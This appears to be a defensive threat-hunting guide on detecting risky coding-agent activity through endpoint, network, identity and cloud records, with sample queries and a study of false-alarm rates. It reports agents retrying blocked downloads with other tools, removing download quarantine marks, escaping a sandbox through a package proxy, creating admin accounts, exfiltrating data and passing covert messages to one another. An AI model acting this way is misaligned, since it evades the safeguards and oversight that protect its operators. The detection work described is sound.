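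An MCP server's software can change even when its configuration stays the same. Help Net Security reports that James Lagermann of the network-security company Corelight found an MCP server in the company's laboratory that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the packages a program needs) in five weeks. Its configuration specified one fixed release throughout. The team should therefore record which packages each MCP server actually loads.

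### New startup items

An agent, or a program it started, may have installed a startup item, which runs automatically when the computer starts or the user signs in, so it will keep running after the session ends. To test this hypothesis on Windows, the team searches for new files in the startup folder and new scheduled tasks. On macOS it searches for new LaunchAgents (files that tell the system what to start for a user), and on Linux for new cron entries, which run commands at set times or at startup.

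An agent may add a startup item for a simple reason, such as a developer asking it to keep a test server available after a restart. In an example from Sophos, Cursor ran a PowerShell script that tried to place another script in the Windows startup folder, and a Sophos rule blocked it. The file name mentioned an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the file's contents and could not confirm its purpose. A team that hunts for startup items should therefore collect a copy of the file as well as its name.

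A startup item is urgent if it opens a tunnel, downloads code or imitates the name of a system component. The team also has to track the item after it is installed, because the operating system starts the program itself at the next sign-in and the process tree no longer leads back to the agent. In Elastic's macOS case, a tunnel program ran first under a shell and later under `launchd`, the macOS service that starts such items. A query that follows only the agent's descendant processes would lose the program once `launchd` started it.

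### Repeated attempts with different tools after a block

When a control blocks an action, an agent often tries another way to do it. The team can search for a block event, then for later attempts by the same session to reach the same web address, file or account, even with a different program. The search should include successful attempts, which a list of blocks would omit.

In one case Sophos recorded, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website using `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates that attackers also use for downloads. Sophos blocked it, and Codex tried again one second later with a different output location. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked.

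A harmless agent may now switch tools to keep trying, which security teams used to treat as a sign of a human attacker because a simple script does not adapt. What the agent is trying to reach is therefore better evidence of risk than its persistence. Repeated attempts to fetch Python suggest that the developer needs an approved way to install it. Repeated attempts to read a password store, stop the security software or reach a system outside the task need an immediate response.

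An attempt to weaken a check on downloaded software is another sign to look for. In another case described by Elastic, Claude Code, running with its permission prompts off, downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection. It then tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files and to give the program a new signature.

### Unexpected tunnels and remote-access programs

A tunnel program connects out to a relay on the internet, which gives the laptop a public address. Outsiders can then reach a service on the laptop even though the firewall blocks incoming connections. The hypothesis is that an agent or code editor has exposed the laptop this way. The team searches process-start records for tunnel programs such as `cloudflared` and `ngrok`, SSH sessions that forward connections back to the laptop, and remote-desktop software. It then checks the parent process and destination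 of each match.

Developers use tunnels to show unfinished work to a colleague or to test a service that needs a public address. The case becomes urgent if the tunnel exposes an administration page, if a startup item keeps it open, or if a remote-access program connects to a server the company does not recognize.

A reputable program can still be part of an attack. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) describes an extension presented as the coding assistant of Moltbot, a popular open-source agent. Moltbot had no such extension. The fake one installed a genuine copy of ScreenConnect, a commercial remote-desktop program, and configured it to connect to the attackers' relay. A search for known malware could have missed ScreenConnect, but checking its relay address against the company's approved list would have exposed it.

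### A case with two explanations

Several of these signs can appear together without proving an attack. On 23 July 2026, two separate hunts led Elastic to the same developer's Mac. One began with a domain with a poor reputation, and the other with related endpoint alerts, including one for a startup item created through an AI tool. Security software had been raising alerts on the machine since 20 July, mostly about tunnel and VPN programs.

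The telemetry from 23 July showed the following activity under Claude Code, which had started with an option to bypass permission prompts:

- A shell contacted the login page of a web application at a temporary tunnel address until the page responded. It then sent a user name and password and retrieved figures on spending.
- `cloudflared` made a service on the Mac available on the internet.
- New LaunchAgents kept the application and its tunnels running, and one of them checked every 60 seconds.
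- The session searched for related processes on the machine.

These commands could come from an attacker using the agent to gain lasting access. The repeated checks of a remote address resemble malware waiting for instructions, and the commands contained status messages in Russian. They could also come from a developer who had asked Claude Code to publish an advertising dashboard from the laptop and keep it online. In that case, the repeated checks only tested whether the page worked, and the search for processes checked whether its parts were still running. The Russian messages do little to distinguish the two explanations.

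Elastic did not resolve the question. The next step would be to check the agent's prompt log or talk to the developer. Even if the explanation is innocent, there are problems to fix, because the password was visible in the process records and the tunnel had exposed a private application to the public internet. Elastic recommends that analysts never close such alerts automatically just because a trusted coding agent is in the process tree.

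### A rule for everything that an agent starts

Searching by hand for each of these signs takes time. Elastic (2026) has published a rule that instead collects the alerts its endpoint software has already raised and selects those that lead back to an AI tool. It works in four steps:

1. It finds process-start events whose parent is on a list of AI tools, such as Claude, Cursor, Codex or Copilot. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on Node, it searches the command line for the current name and two older ones, Moltbot and Clawdbot.
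2. It collects the unique identifier of each AI process that it finds.
3. It compares these identifiers with the list of ancestors attached to every endpoint alert.
4. It keeps an alert if any of its ancestors is an AI process. It leaves out alerts from four named rules, three of which already deal with AI tools and one with code editors.

The third step matters because agents usually work through shells. If a shell under Claude Code runs a Python script that reads a password store, a rule that checks only the script's direct parent will find the shell and miss Claude Code.

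The rule cannot react to behaviour that no other rule has flagged, such as a quiet change to an instruction file. It also depends on process names, so its entry for `gemini-cli` would probably miss Gemini CLI, which runs under Node. A startup item that the operating system launches later has no AI process among its ancestors, so the rule misses that too.

Elastic rates the rule's severity "critical" and gives it a risk score of 99. Ordinary agents often set off Sophos' blocking rules, so a team should run this rule on its own past data and measure the false alarms before using it to page on-call staff.

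### Mapping the hunts to ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogues that give security teams shared names for attack techniques. ATT&CK covers attacks on computers and networks in general. ATLAS covers attacks that involve AI systems, and had more than 80 techniques when Hernández and Lo Prete wrote about it in March 2026. The ATLAS entries in this table follow their list. Several of the ATT&CK entries follow Elastic's analysis of the macOS case, and the others are the closest matches.

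| Hunt | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Protections off at launch | Impair Defenses | No close match |
| Reads of credentials | Credentials from Password Stores (T1555); Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) |
| Another program reads the agent's configuration | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Credentials from agent configuration (AML.T0083) |
| Changes to instructions, hooks or MCP settings | Event Triggered Execution (T1546), for hooks | Agent configuration modification (AML.T0081); memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000) |
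| New startup items | Launch Agent (T1543.001); Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547); Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) | No close match |
| Repeated attempts after a block | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059); Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), for downloads | Agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) |
| Tunnels and remote access | Protocol Tunneling (T1572); Remote Access Tools (T1219) | Reverse shell (AML.T0072), if the attacker gains a command line |

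Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) could have caused the behaviour in most of these rows, but the analyst should add that label only after finding the injected text. Teams can use the table to find techniques their rules do not cover. An event can match a technique without being malicious. For example, Codex's download of Python fits two ATT&CK techniques. MITRE revises both catalogues, so teams should check the technique IDs against the current release before using them in rules.

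### Working a hunt for the tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026 an attacker placed tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the Cursor editor's marketplace. The copies were available for about 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's security notice, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Cursor estimates that they affected at most 5,000 users.

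According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attack began at Fireworks AI, which ran models for Cursor and had exposed an access key. The attacker used the key to copy old records of coding-agent sessions, some of which contained credentials in readable form. Those credentials gave access to some of Cursor's internal tools, and the attacker later used a stolen internal credential to put the tampered extension into the cache that supplied the marketplace.

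Users had little chance of noticing the attack because the extension appeared under Anthropic's real name and many editors install updates automatically. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an analysis by Phorion, a Mac security company. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. It also added the attacker's key to the user's `authorized_keys` file, which lists the keys that may sign in through SSH, a standard system for remote access. A tunnel to the attacker's server and a startup item were meant to maintain the attacker's access.

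The hunt tests the hypothesis that at least one company machine loaded the tampered extension and still accepts the attacker's key. Analysts use the extension's version to find the affected machines, then check those machines for the key.

Early reports mentioned only version 2.1.313 of the fake Claude Code extension. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) shows that the title of Cursor's notice lists both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. A team that searched only for 2.1.313 on 30 October should also search for 2.1.312.

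The extension version now on a laptop is poor evidence, because Cursor may since have installed a clean update. The team needs past file events that show whether either tampered version was written to Cursor's extension folder. The marketplace supplied the tampered copies from about 09:27 to 20:35 UTC. If endpoint records do not go back that far, the team should treat every machine that used the extension in Cursor that day as possibly affected.

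**Keys.** The attacker's key had the label `svc-telemetry`. An SSH label is only a comment, so the search should compare every new key with a list of approved ones:

```
hosts = FIND machines
        WHERE Cursor's extension folder received Claude Code
              2.1.312 or 2.1.313
        SINCE 2026-10-29 09:27 UTC

FIND changes to authorized_keys files ON hosts
SINCE 2026-10-29 09:27 UTC
WHERE the new key is not on the approved list
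   OR its label is "svc-telemetry"
```

The team should also read the current `authorized_keys` files, in case the endpoint software missed the change. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) reports that Phorion published ready-made queries for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely used EDR product.

**Startup items and connections.** On a Mac, the malware installed a startup file with a name similar to one of Apple's. On Windows, it tried to create a scheduled task named SysMon, which resembles the name of a Microsoft monitoring tool, and used the startup folder if that failed. On Linux, it added a cron entry. It tried to reconnect about every 60 seconds. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, but the scripts remained on users' machines. Failed SSH connections at one-minute intervals can therefore still reveal a machine that needs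 cleaning.

**Logins.** Phorion recommends searching the SSH logs for logins from `localhost` (the machine itself) that used the planted key, since finding the key does not show that anyone used it. The attacker's tunnel ended on the victim's machine, so a login through it would appear to come from that same machine.

The results support different conclusions:

| What the team finds | What it can conclude |
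|---|---|
| Neither version arrived, and the records cover the whole period | The marketplace attack did not reach this machine |
| An affected version arrived, but the editor never loaded it | The code had no chance to run |
| The editor loaded it, but there is no planted key or startup item | Details of the machine may have left, and someone may have removed the traces |
| The key or a startup item is present | The malware ran, though the remote access may not have worked |
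| A local login used the planted key | The attacker gained access, and every credential on the machine is at risk |

The remote access probably failed on most Windows and Mac machines, because the key works only if SSH is running, and the extension normally lacked the administrator rights to start it. On Macs, Phorion also found a faulty check that often skipped this step. The key is still dangerous because it would start to work if the user later turned on Remote Login, the macOS name for SSH access.

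Removing or updating the extension leaves the key and the startup scripts in place. Cursor advises users to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace every credential those machines could reach, from a different, trusted computer. It provides cleanup scripts only for macOS and Windows, so teams on Linux have to check the cron entry and the key themselves.

Reports differed on whether the tampered extension also reached Open VSX, a marketplace that several other editors use. Phorion said it had found the package there, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, another security company, disputed this. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, which covers Cursor's later incident report, also states that the attackers did not compromise Open VSX. A team that uses Windsurf or another editor based on VS Code can run the same search on its extension folders with little effort.

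This hunt depended on published version numbers and a known key label, neither of which existed on the morning of the attack. The hunts for new startup items and unexpected tunnels could have found the same machines without this information. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends permanent alerts for both, and for unexpected changes to SSH keys. A code editor rarely has a reason to add an SSH key, so the SSH alert should produce few false alarms, and it could have exposed the extension within minutes of its first installation.

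## Signs to look for in network, identity and cloud records

Endpoint records can show an agent reading a cloud key, but not someone later using that key from another computer. They may also be missing for build servers and employees' personal laptops. Network, identity and cloud records fill some of these gaps, although agents make several of the usual searches less reliable.

### What encrypted traffic still shows

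Agents send most of their traffic over HTTPS, which hides the contents of requests and replies. The network can still record:

- the destination's address and usually its name, which most encrypted connections reveal when they start;
- the time and length of the connection;
- the amount of data sent in each direction;
- the names that the machine looked up through the company's DNS servers.

A web proxy, which passes requests from company machines to the internet, can log which user or machine made each connection. If the proxy decrypts traffic, its log can also include the full web address and the type of request. Without decryption, downloading public code from GitHub and uploading private code to a stranger's GitHub account both appear as connections to the same host, and differ only in the amount of data sent in each direction.

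### Why traffic to the model provider is hard to judge

Network teams often search for beaconing, in which malware repeatedly contacts its controller, and for unusually large uploads. A coding agent in normal use produces both patterns. It contacts its model provider every few seconds, and Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) notes that each request carries the session's accumulated context.

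Uploads therefore grow much faster than the work does. Suppose that each cycle adds 10 KB to the conversation and that the agent sends the whole conversation every time. The total upload after *n* cycles is:

10 KB × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

After 100 cycles the agent has sent about 50 MB, although only 1 MB of it was new. Agents that summarise earlier work send less, so two sessions of the same length can send very different amounts of data.

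Exempting the model provider from these rules would remove the false alarms, but the rules would then miss some attacks. Security Arsenal's *Numbat and AI Agent Observability* (2026) warns that stolen data can travel inside a prompt. Malware such as SesameOp can also receive commands through a model provider's service. Network records can't show which customer account a request used, because the access key is encrypted.

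It is more useful to search for the programs that contact model services. Elastic's published rule *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025) flags lookups of more than 120 host names by scripting tools and by unsigned programs in unusual folders. Elastic labels the rule's noise "high" and recommends it for learning what normal model traffic looks like, not for identifying malicious traffic on its own. The team can then compare the results with the agents' own logs. If a laptop contacts Anthropic when Claude Code's log shows no model requests, another program may be responsible, or the logging may have failed.

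### First-seen destinations

The hypothesis is that an agent has contacted a server unrelated to the company's normal work. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) tests this on Macs by raising an alert when a listed AI tool connects to a domain that no listed tool has contacted in the previous seven days.

Three features of the rule limit what it finds:

- The list contains agents and package tools such as `claude`, `codex` and `npx`, but not `curl` or Python. A connection made by a script that the agent started would produce no alert.
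- The seven-day history covers the whole fleet. If one developer's agent used a domain on Monday, another agent's first visit on Wednesday goes unnoticed.
- The exclusions cover GitHub, Hugging Face and much of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where anyone can open an account and receive data.

A team can adapt the rule to select every process that descends from an agent and to keep a separate history for each group of machines. A 30-day history would also prevent repeated alerts about monthly tasks.

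Most matches will be new MCP servers, package sites or addresses that a vendor has just started to use. Elastic advises analysts to check how old the domain is, which other machines have contacted it, and whether someone recently changed the agent's configuration. A new domain is more worrying if the agent had just read an outside web page or a credential.

### Unapproved model endpoints

An agent trusts its model endpoint, the address where it sends requests to the model. Whoever runs that endpoint receives the agent's context and can return tool calls for the agent to carry out.

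Security Arsenal describes an experiment, first reported by the SANS Internet Storm Center, in which a researcher put a fake model service on the internet. Scanners found it, gave it the names of popular models and added it to lists of "free" services. It then received a real coding session, including the conversation, file listings, folder paths and the tools available on the developer's machine. The researcher sent no harmful reply. The session shows how much a developer can expose without noticing, though a single case can't show how common the problem is.

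The team can look for unapproved endpoints in three ways:

1. Compare the model services in DNS and proxy logs with an approved list.
2. Search for connections from developer tools to outside addresses on ports that model servers often use, such as 11434, 8000 and 8080. Ordinary web applications also use the last two.
3. Search process records and configuration files for settings that change the model's address, such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL` and `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. Company gateways use the same settings, so the query has to check the new address as well.

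If an agent has used an unknown endpoint, the team should assume that the endpoint's operator has everything the session contained. The team should replace any exposed credentials and check which commands the agent ran and what code it wrote.

Records from the company's own model servers need a similar search for incoming connections. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) found repeated requests in decoy servers' logs from people looking for open models to use. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy model servers to run hacking or reverse-engineering tools. Connections from the internet to a model server that only employees should use therefore need immediate attention.

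### Unusual name lookups

A program can send data out through DNS even where a firewall blocks web traffic, by putting text in the names it looks up. This typically appears as lookups of many long, different names under one parent domain. Content-delivery networks and security products also generate such names, so the team should first exclude the parent domains that most of its machines use.

It is worth searching separately for bursts of failed lookups. An agent guessing the name of a documentation site usually produces a few failures, but hundreds of guesses at internal server names suggest that it may be mapping the network. Elastic also has rules for lookups by recently created programs and for scripts that look up the addresses of managed clusters running Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across groups of machines. A cluster lookup would be hard to explain on a documentation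 writer's laptop.

### Internal scanning

An agent that explores beyond its task may contact many internal machines, or many ports on one machine, in a short time. The search counts the different addresses and ports that each source tries:

```
FIND internal connection attempts, including failures
GROUP BY source machine, agent process tree, 5-minute period
WHERE the number of different hosts > 30
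   OR the number of different ports on one host > 100
```

The thresholds are starting points, and the team should test them on a few weeks of past data. Approved vulnerability scanners will exceed them and can be exempted. An agent repairing a web service may try several ports on its own machine, but it has little reason to sweep a whole network.

Firewall logs show only traffic that crosses the firewall, so a scan between two machines on the same part of the network may appear only in endpoint or flow records. The alerts OpenAI received before its agents broke into Hugging Face included one for a port sweep.

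### Uploads to file-sharing and paste services

An agent that cannot receive incoming connections can still leave data on a public service for somebody else to collect. OpenAI reports that during the break-in its agents returned results through paste services, which publish text, and webhooks, web addresses that receive automated messages. They also used public Hugging Face datasets. A script on the compromised machines checked one dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to it. HiddenLayer, a security company, found two public repositories that the agents had used, and it listed 544 objects in them.

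The team should search for connections to file-sharing, paste, webhook and code-hosting services in which the machine sent more data than it received. A search for hostile domains would miss these connections because the services are legitimate. The team can then check whether the destination account belongs to the company, which requires a decrypting proxy, the agent's log or the service's audit records. Regular contact that continues after the agent's session ends is another reason to investigate.

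Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* looks for an AI tool encoding or splitting data shortly before network activity. Elastic claims that legitimate AI workflows rarely do this, but an agent that deploys software may compress files before sending them, so a team should check the claim on its own machines.

### Package proxies

A package proxy is an internal service that fetches software packages for machines that are not allowed to connect to the internet. The proxy has access to both the internet and the isolated machines, so an agent that takes control of it can reach the internet, which is how OpenAI's agents left their sandbox.

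The proxy is also one of the easier services to monitor, because build machines make short connections, download small files and mostly request packages that exist. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends alerts for four departures from that pattern. The table adds possible explanations.

| Sign at the proxy | Possible innocent cause | Possible harmful cause |
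|---|---|---|
| A connection stays open for a long time | A very large package or a slow outside server | The client is using the proxy as a relay |
| A large amount of data moves outward | An authorised machine is publishing a package | The client is sending files out or storing them for others |
| A client requests many packages that do not exist | A spelling mistake in a build file, or package names that the model invented | The client is probing the proxy or using names as messages |
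| A client calls an administrative path | Maintenance by an administrator | The client is trying to change settings or gain rights |

The last sign should produce the fewest false alarms, because a machine that only downloads packages does not need to call the proxy's administration, configuration or token-refresh paths. GitLab recommends blocking these paths for such machines, and blocked attempts can still raise an alert.

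GitLab does not give thresholds or false alarm measurements. For the other three signs, the team can record two weeks of normal traffic and set limits for each kind of client. Machines that publish packages and machines that only install them need separate limits.

The proxy's outgoing connections also need monitoring. The proxy should contact only the few package registries it serves, so a request to a paste service or an internal administration page shows that it has been misused or misconfigured. This check works even if the client's request to the proxy looked normal.

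### Messages between agents

Agents can use a shared service to leave messages for one another. On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked a file wrote a note in the package proxy asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential with write access to the proxy, so they did not need to break into anything.

OpenAI later rebuilt the proxy, and the agents started putting their messages in directory names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. The agents had first noticed one another through file paths in the proxy's shared cache. One directory name began with `zzASK`, followed by the names of the receiving and sending agents and a long question about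 a task.

A search of file contents would miss that message. Two other signs are easier to find.

The first sign is a write where the team expects only reads. The search selects every request that creates, changes or deletes something on a package store, data cache or documentation server, except those from the few accounts that publish there. It has to include the creation of empty directories, because their names can carry messages.

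The second sign is a name that carries text. Package names and versions are usually short and follow fixed patterns, so the team can decode each requested path, remove known package names and sort the rest by length and number of words. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a web address contains the text "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?". Read requests need this check too, because even if the file does not exist, a shared log or cache may record the requested name where other agents can see it.

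Long names of random letters and numbers are often software-generated identifiers, and a single note may be an agent's reminder to itself. The evidence that agents are passing messages is stronger when one agent creates an unusual name and an agent on an unrelated task requests it soon afterwards. The team should then copy the names, times and client identities before it cleans the store. Agents can also pass messages through other shared places, such as issue trackers and storage buckets.

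### Separate identities for agents

Identity records are much less useful if an agent signs in as the person who started it. When a developer's account reads 200 secrets from a cloud service, the log does not show whether the developer or the agent did it. The team also has no clear baseline for the account, because people do many kinds of work. And it can't suspend the agent's access without locking out the developer.

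Security Arsenal recommends using dedicated service accounts for agents and recording which user, machine and credentials started each session. An analyst can then suspend one agent and still find the responsible person.

Sharing one account among all agents makes it harder to trace a request to its source. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package proxy, so the credential alone could not identify which workload had made a request. Giving each run its own short-lived identity makes the records clearer, but administrators then have more to manage. An agent that can still read the user's credentials on the laptop could also act under the user's identity instead of its own.

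### Identity and cloud hunts

Cloud providers keep audit logs of who created, changed or read a resource. The team should first check what these logs contain. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, records most administrative actions by default but not reads of individual stored files, and customers of Amazon's managed Kubernetes service have to turn on its audit log.

Analysts can find **a token or key used from a new place** by comparing each use with the places where it has appeared before. Office networks, VPNs and build services change addresses often, so comparing network operators usually works better than comparing exact addresses. A cloud machine's credential used from a home connection is strong evidence of theft. Elastic also recommends checking the first time an identity calls `GetCallerIdentity`, an Amazon command that returns the owner of a credential. Deployment tools use it routinely,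 but people who have just found a key also use it to work out what the key gives access to.

One sign is **an identity gaining permissions during a session**. Analysts can sort the identity's events by time and look for a sequence such as a check of its own permissions, several refusals, a new role or token, and then a successful action that the cloud service had refused earlier. In Kubernetes, the relevant records include `SelfSubjectRulesReview`, which lists an identity's own permissions, and `TokenRequest`, which creates a token for a service account. An approved deployment may also switch to a stronger role, but usually to the same one each time. The case is urgent if the identity rapidly reads many secrets after the change.

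The team searches for **new accounts, keys or devices** that an agent created or that appeared during its session. It has to check individual applications as well as the central sign-in system. OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts in the package proxy's own user list, where a search of company accounts could have missed them. At Hugging Face, the agents used stolen credentials to add an outside machine to the company's VPN. The team should disable an unexplained account immediately, because it may still work after the original token has expired.

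**Changes to network rules.** The search covers new public addresses, firewall exceptions, routes and load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic between machines. OpenAI's agents created public load balancers that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. An agent that manages infrastructure may have permission to make such changes, so the team should compare each one with an approved request. Changes by an agent that only tests code are more suspicious because its job doesn't require them.

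**One credential used by many workloads.** The search counts the machines, containers and agent runs that use each credential in an hour. A sudden rise from one to 20 may mean agents are sharing it, or an automated job has started more copies. If the company designed the credential for sharing, the count is of little use, and the team should replace it with separate credentials before relying on this hunt.

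Elastic lists published rules for many of these events and matches them to public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in. It did not run the rules on Hugging Face's own records, so the list can guide monitoring but does not measure how much the rules would have caught.

### A joined hunt

A credential read is more suspicious when the same process tree contacts an unfamiliar server soon afterwards. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff discovered the July break-in through signals that an AI system helped connect.

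The following example and all its figures are invented. It covers a fleet of 1,000 developer laptops over 14 days. The hypothesis is that an agent read a credential file and sent its contents to an unfamiliar server within five minutes.

```
reads = FIND file reads in the past 14 days
        WHERE the file is on the credential list
          AND the process is an agent or descends from one
          AND NOT (the agent is reading its own login token)

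FOR EACH read IN reads
    FIND outside connections
    WHERE the host and agent process tree are the same
      AND the connection starts 0 to 5 minutes after the read
      AND the destination is not an approved model service
      AND no machine contacted the destination
          in the 30 days before the read

GROUP BY agent session, destination
```

| Filter | What remains |
|---|---|
| All reads of listed credential files | 48,000 reads |
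| An agent or one of its descendants read the file | 6,200 reads |
| Exclude agents reading their own login tokens | 1,450 reads |
| The same process tree made an outside connection within five minutes | 1,390 reads |
| At least one connection went somewhere other than an approved model service | 410 reads |
| At least one of those destinations was new to the fleet | 23 reads |
| Combine reads with the same session and destination | 9 cases |

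The five-minute limit removes only 60 reads at first, because agents contact their model providers all the time. It becomes useful after the query excludes those providers. The first-seen filter then makes the largest proportional cut, from 410 reads to 23.

An analyst compares the nine cases with the agents' tasks. In five, a developer had asked the agent to deploy software to a new customer's server. Three involved MCP servers that the company had approved that week. In the last case, the developer had asked for spelling corrections in a manual, but a script running under the agent opened an SSH private key and contacted a domain registered four days earlier. The script sent only 6 KB, too little to trigger a volume rule.

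The team replaces the key straight away, then searches the identity logs for any use of it since it was read. It also looks for other machines that contacted the domain and checks the agent's log for the text that led to the script.

The query would miss a key sent inside a prompt to an approved model service or uploaded to a site that the fleet already uses. It would also miss a script that waited ten minutes. For the few credentials that could do the most damage, the team can remove the first-seen filter and extend the period to a day, since there should still be few enough results to read.

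Security teams can also plant a canary, a false credential that no legitimate task uses, in the folders where agents work. Security Arsenal recommends this for detecting leaked sessions. If anyone tries to use the canary, the team learns that data has leaked, even if the network records showed only ordinary traffic to a model provider.

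## Judging a finding and stopping the agent

Hunts and alerts produce findings, which are records of agent actions that might be harmful. An analyst must determine whether each action was part of legitimate work and, if it wasn't, stop the agent before it does more damage. Most findings are harmless, so the few harmful ones are easy to dismiss.

### Why most findings are harmless

Coding agents run many of the same commands as intruders, and many detection rules date from before such agents existed. Sophos saw agents set off alarms on its customers' machines. It did not measure how many of those alarms were false, but two other reviews did measure false alarms.

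Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, analysed alerts from customers of Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. About 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts, or 0.43%, concerned AI tools. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, which is nearly an eightfold increase. (The same article also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months and does not reconcile the two figures.) Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three classes:

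| Class | Share | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | The signed installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application sets off a ransomware rule |
| Security risk | 5.8% | 4,200 | A code editor's agent opens a tunnel from the laptop to the public internet |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email uses the name of an AI company |

None of the confirmed attacks came from a customer's own agent. Severity labels did little to help find the serious cases. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all the alerts with a "critical" verdict. The rule treats a Windows program that unpacks files as a sign of an intruder moving tools through the network, but a developer's agent was using the program to set up a shell.

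Intezer has a commercial interest in these figures because its product closes harmless alerts automatically. The product closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts this way and passed 5.4% to a human analyst. The counts also leave out attacks that triggered no rule, so the 0.02% does not measure how often attackers succeed against agents. Each of the 4,200 security risks exposed a company to attack but was not itself an attack, and analysts had to find these risks among 16 times as many false alarms.

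Snowflake, a cloud data company, got a similar result from a detector made specifically for agents. The detector reads a whole session in order, including the user's request, the tool calls and their results. It looks mainly for people who use an agent for hacking or other unauthorised work. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in Snowflake's internal data:

- 561 sessions (92%) were authorised engineering or security work.
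- 21 (3.4%) were confirmed detections.
- 2 were candidate detections.
- 26 needed more context.

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions proved harmful, only 8% of the flags would have been correct. The authorised work included security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence in its verdict could replace knowledge of the context.

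Snowflake does not present these results as the detector's accuracy in production. The reviewers looked only at flagged sessions, so they could not tell how many harmful sessions the detector missed.

### Why rare harm leads to false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. The published results for Agent-Sentry, a research system that blocks prompt injections, show how large the effect can be.

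Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a system that records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an email the agent read. It checks an action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of tool calls and the sources of their values with earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or passes it on.
2. An allowlist permits sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, if they are already known and come from a trusted source.
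3. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request.

For example, a user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but injected text contains an instruction to email a colleague. The colleague's address is on the allowlist, so the allowlist alone would permit the email. Agent-Sentry passes the action to the language model because the address came from untrusted text, and the model blocks the email because the user did not ask for one.

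In one test, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.4% of benign runs, so it wrongly stopped 4.6% of them. The share of correct flags depends on these rates and on how common harmful runs are:

correct share = (*h* × *d*) / (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

Here *h* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful runs that the system flags (0.943), and *f* is the share of harmless runs that it flags (0.046). For a fleet with 10,000 runs, the formula gives:

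| | If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful | If 1 run in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 1 | 100 |
| Harmful runs flagged, on average | 0.94 | 94 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 460 | 455 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.2% | 17% |

The number of false alarms is nearly the same in both columns. In the first case, half of the flags would be correct only if the system flagged at most about one harmless run in 10,600.

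Nobody knows the real share of harmful runs, but OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents gives a rough idea. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest alert level. The rate of moderate alerts was at most about one in 10,000 runs, so the first column is probably closer to ordinary coding work. However, the monitor may have missed harmful runs, and OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on coding rather than on research runs such as those that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

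A flag is still useful because it multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by about 20 (94.3% divided by 4.6%). If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a second, independent sign of the same strength raises the chance that a flagged run is harmful from 0.2% to about 4%, and a third such sign raises it to about 46%. A hunt that combines several kinds of records can therefore produce a short list worth reading.

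However, the signs have to be independent. One rule in Intezer's data detects ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste a harmful command. Fishbein found that the rule also fires when somebody starts a coding agent with the `--yolo` option, which turns off approval prompts. An alert from this rule and a match for the option therefore count as only one sign.

### Why Agent-Sentry's rates may not apply to a real fleet

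The paper gives the share of benign runs allowed as 95.4% in its introduction but 95.1% in its abstract and results table. The difference hardly matters, since using the lower figure changes the 17% in the table to 16%.

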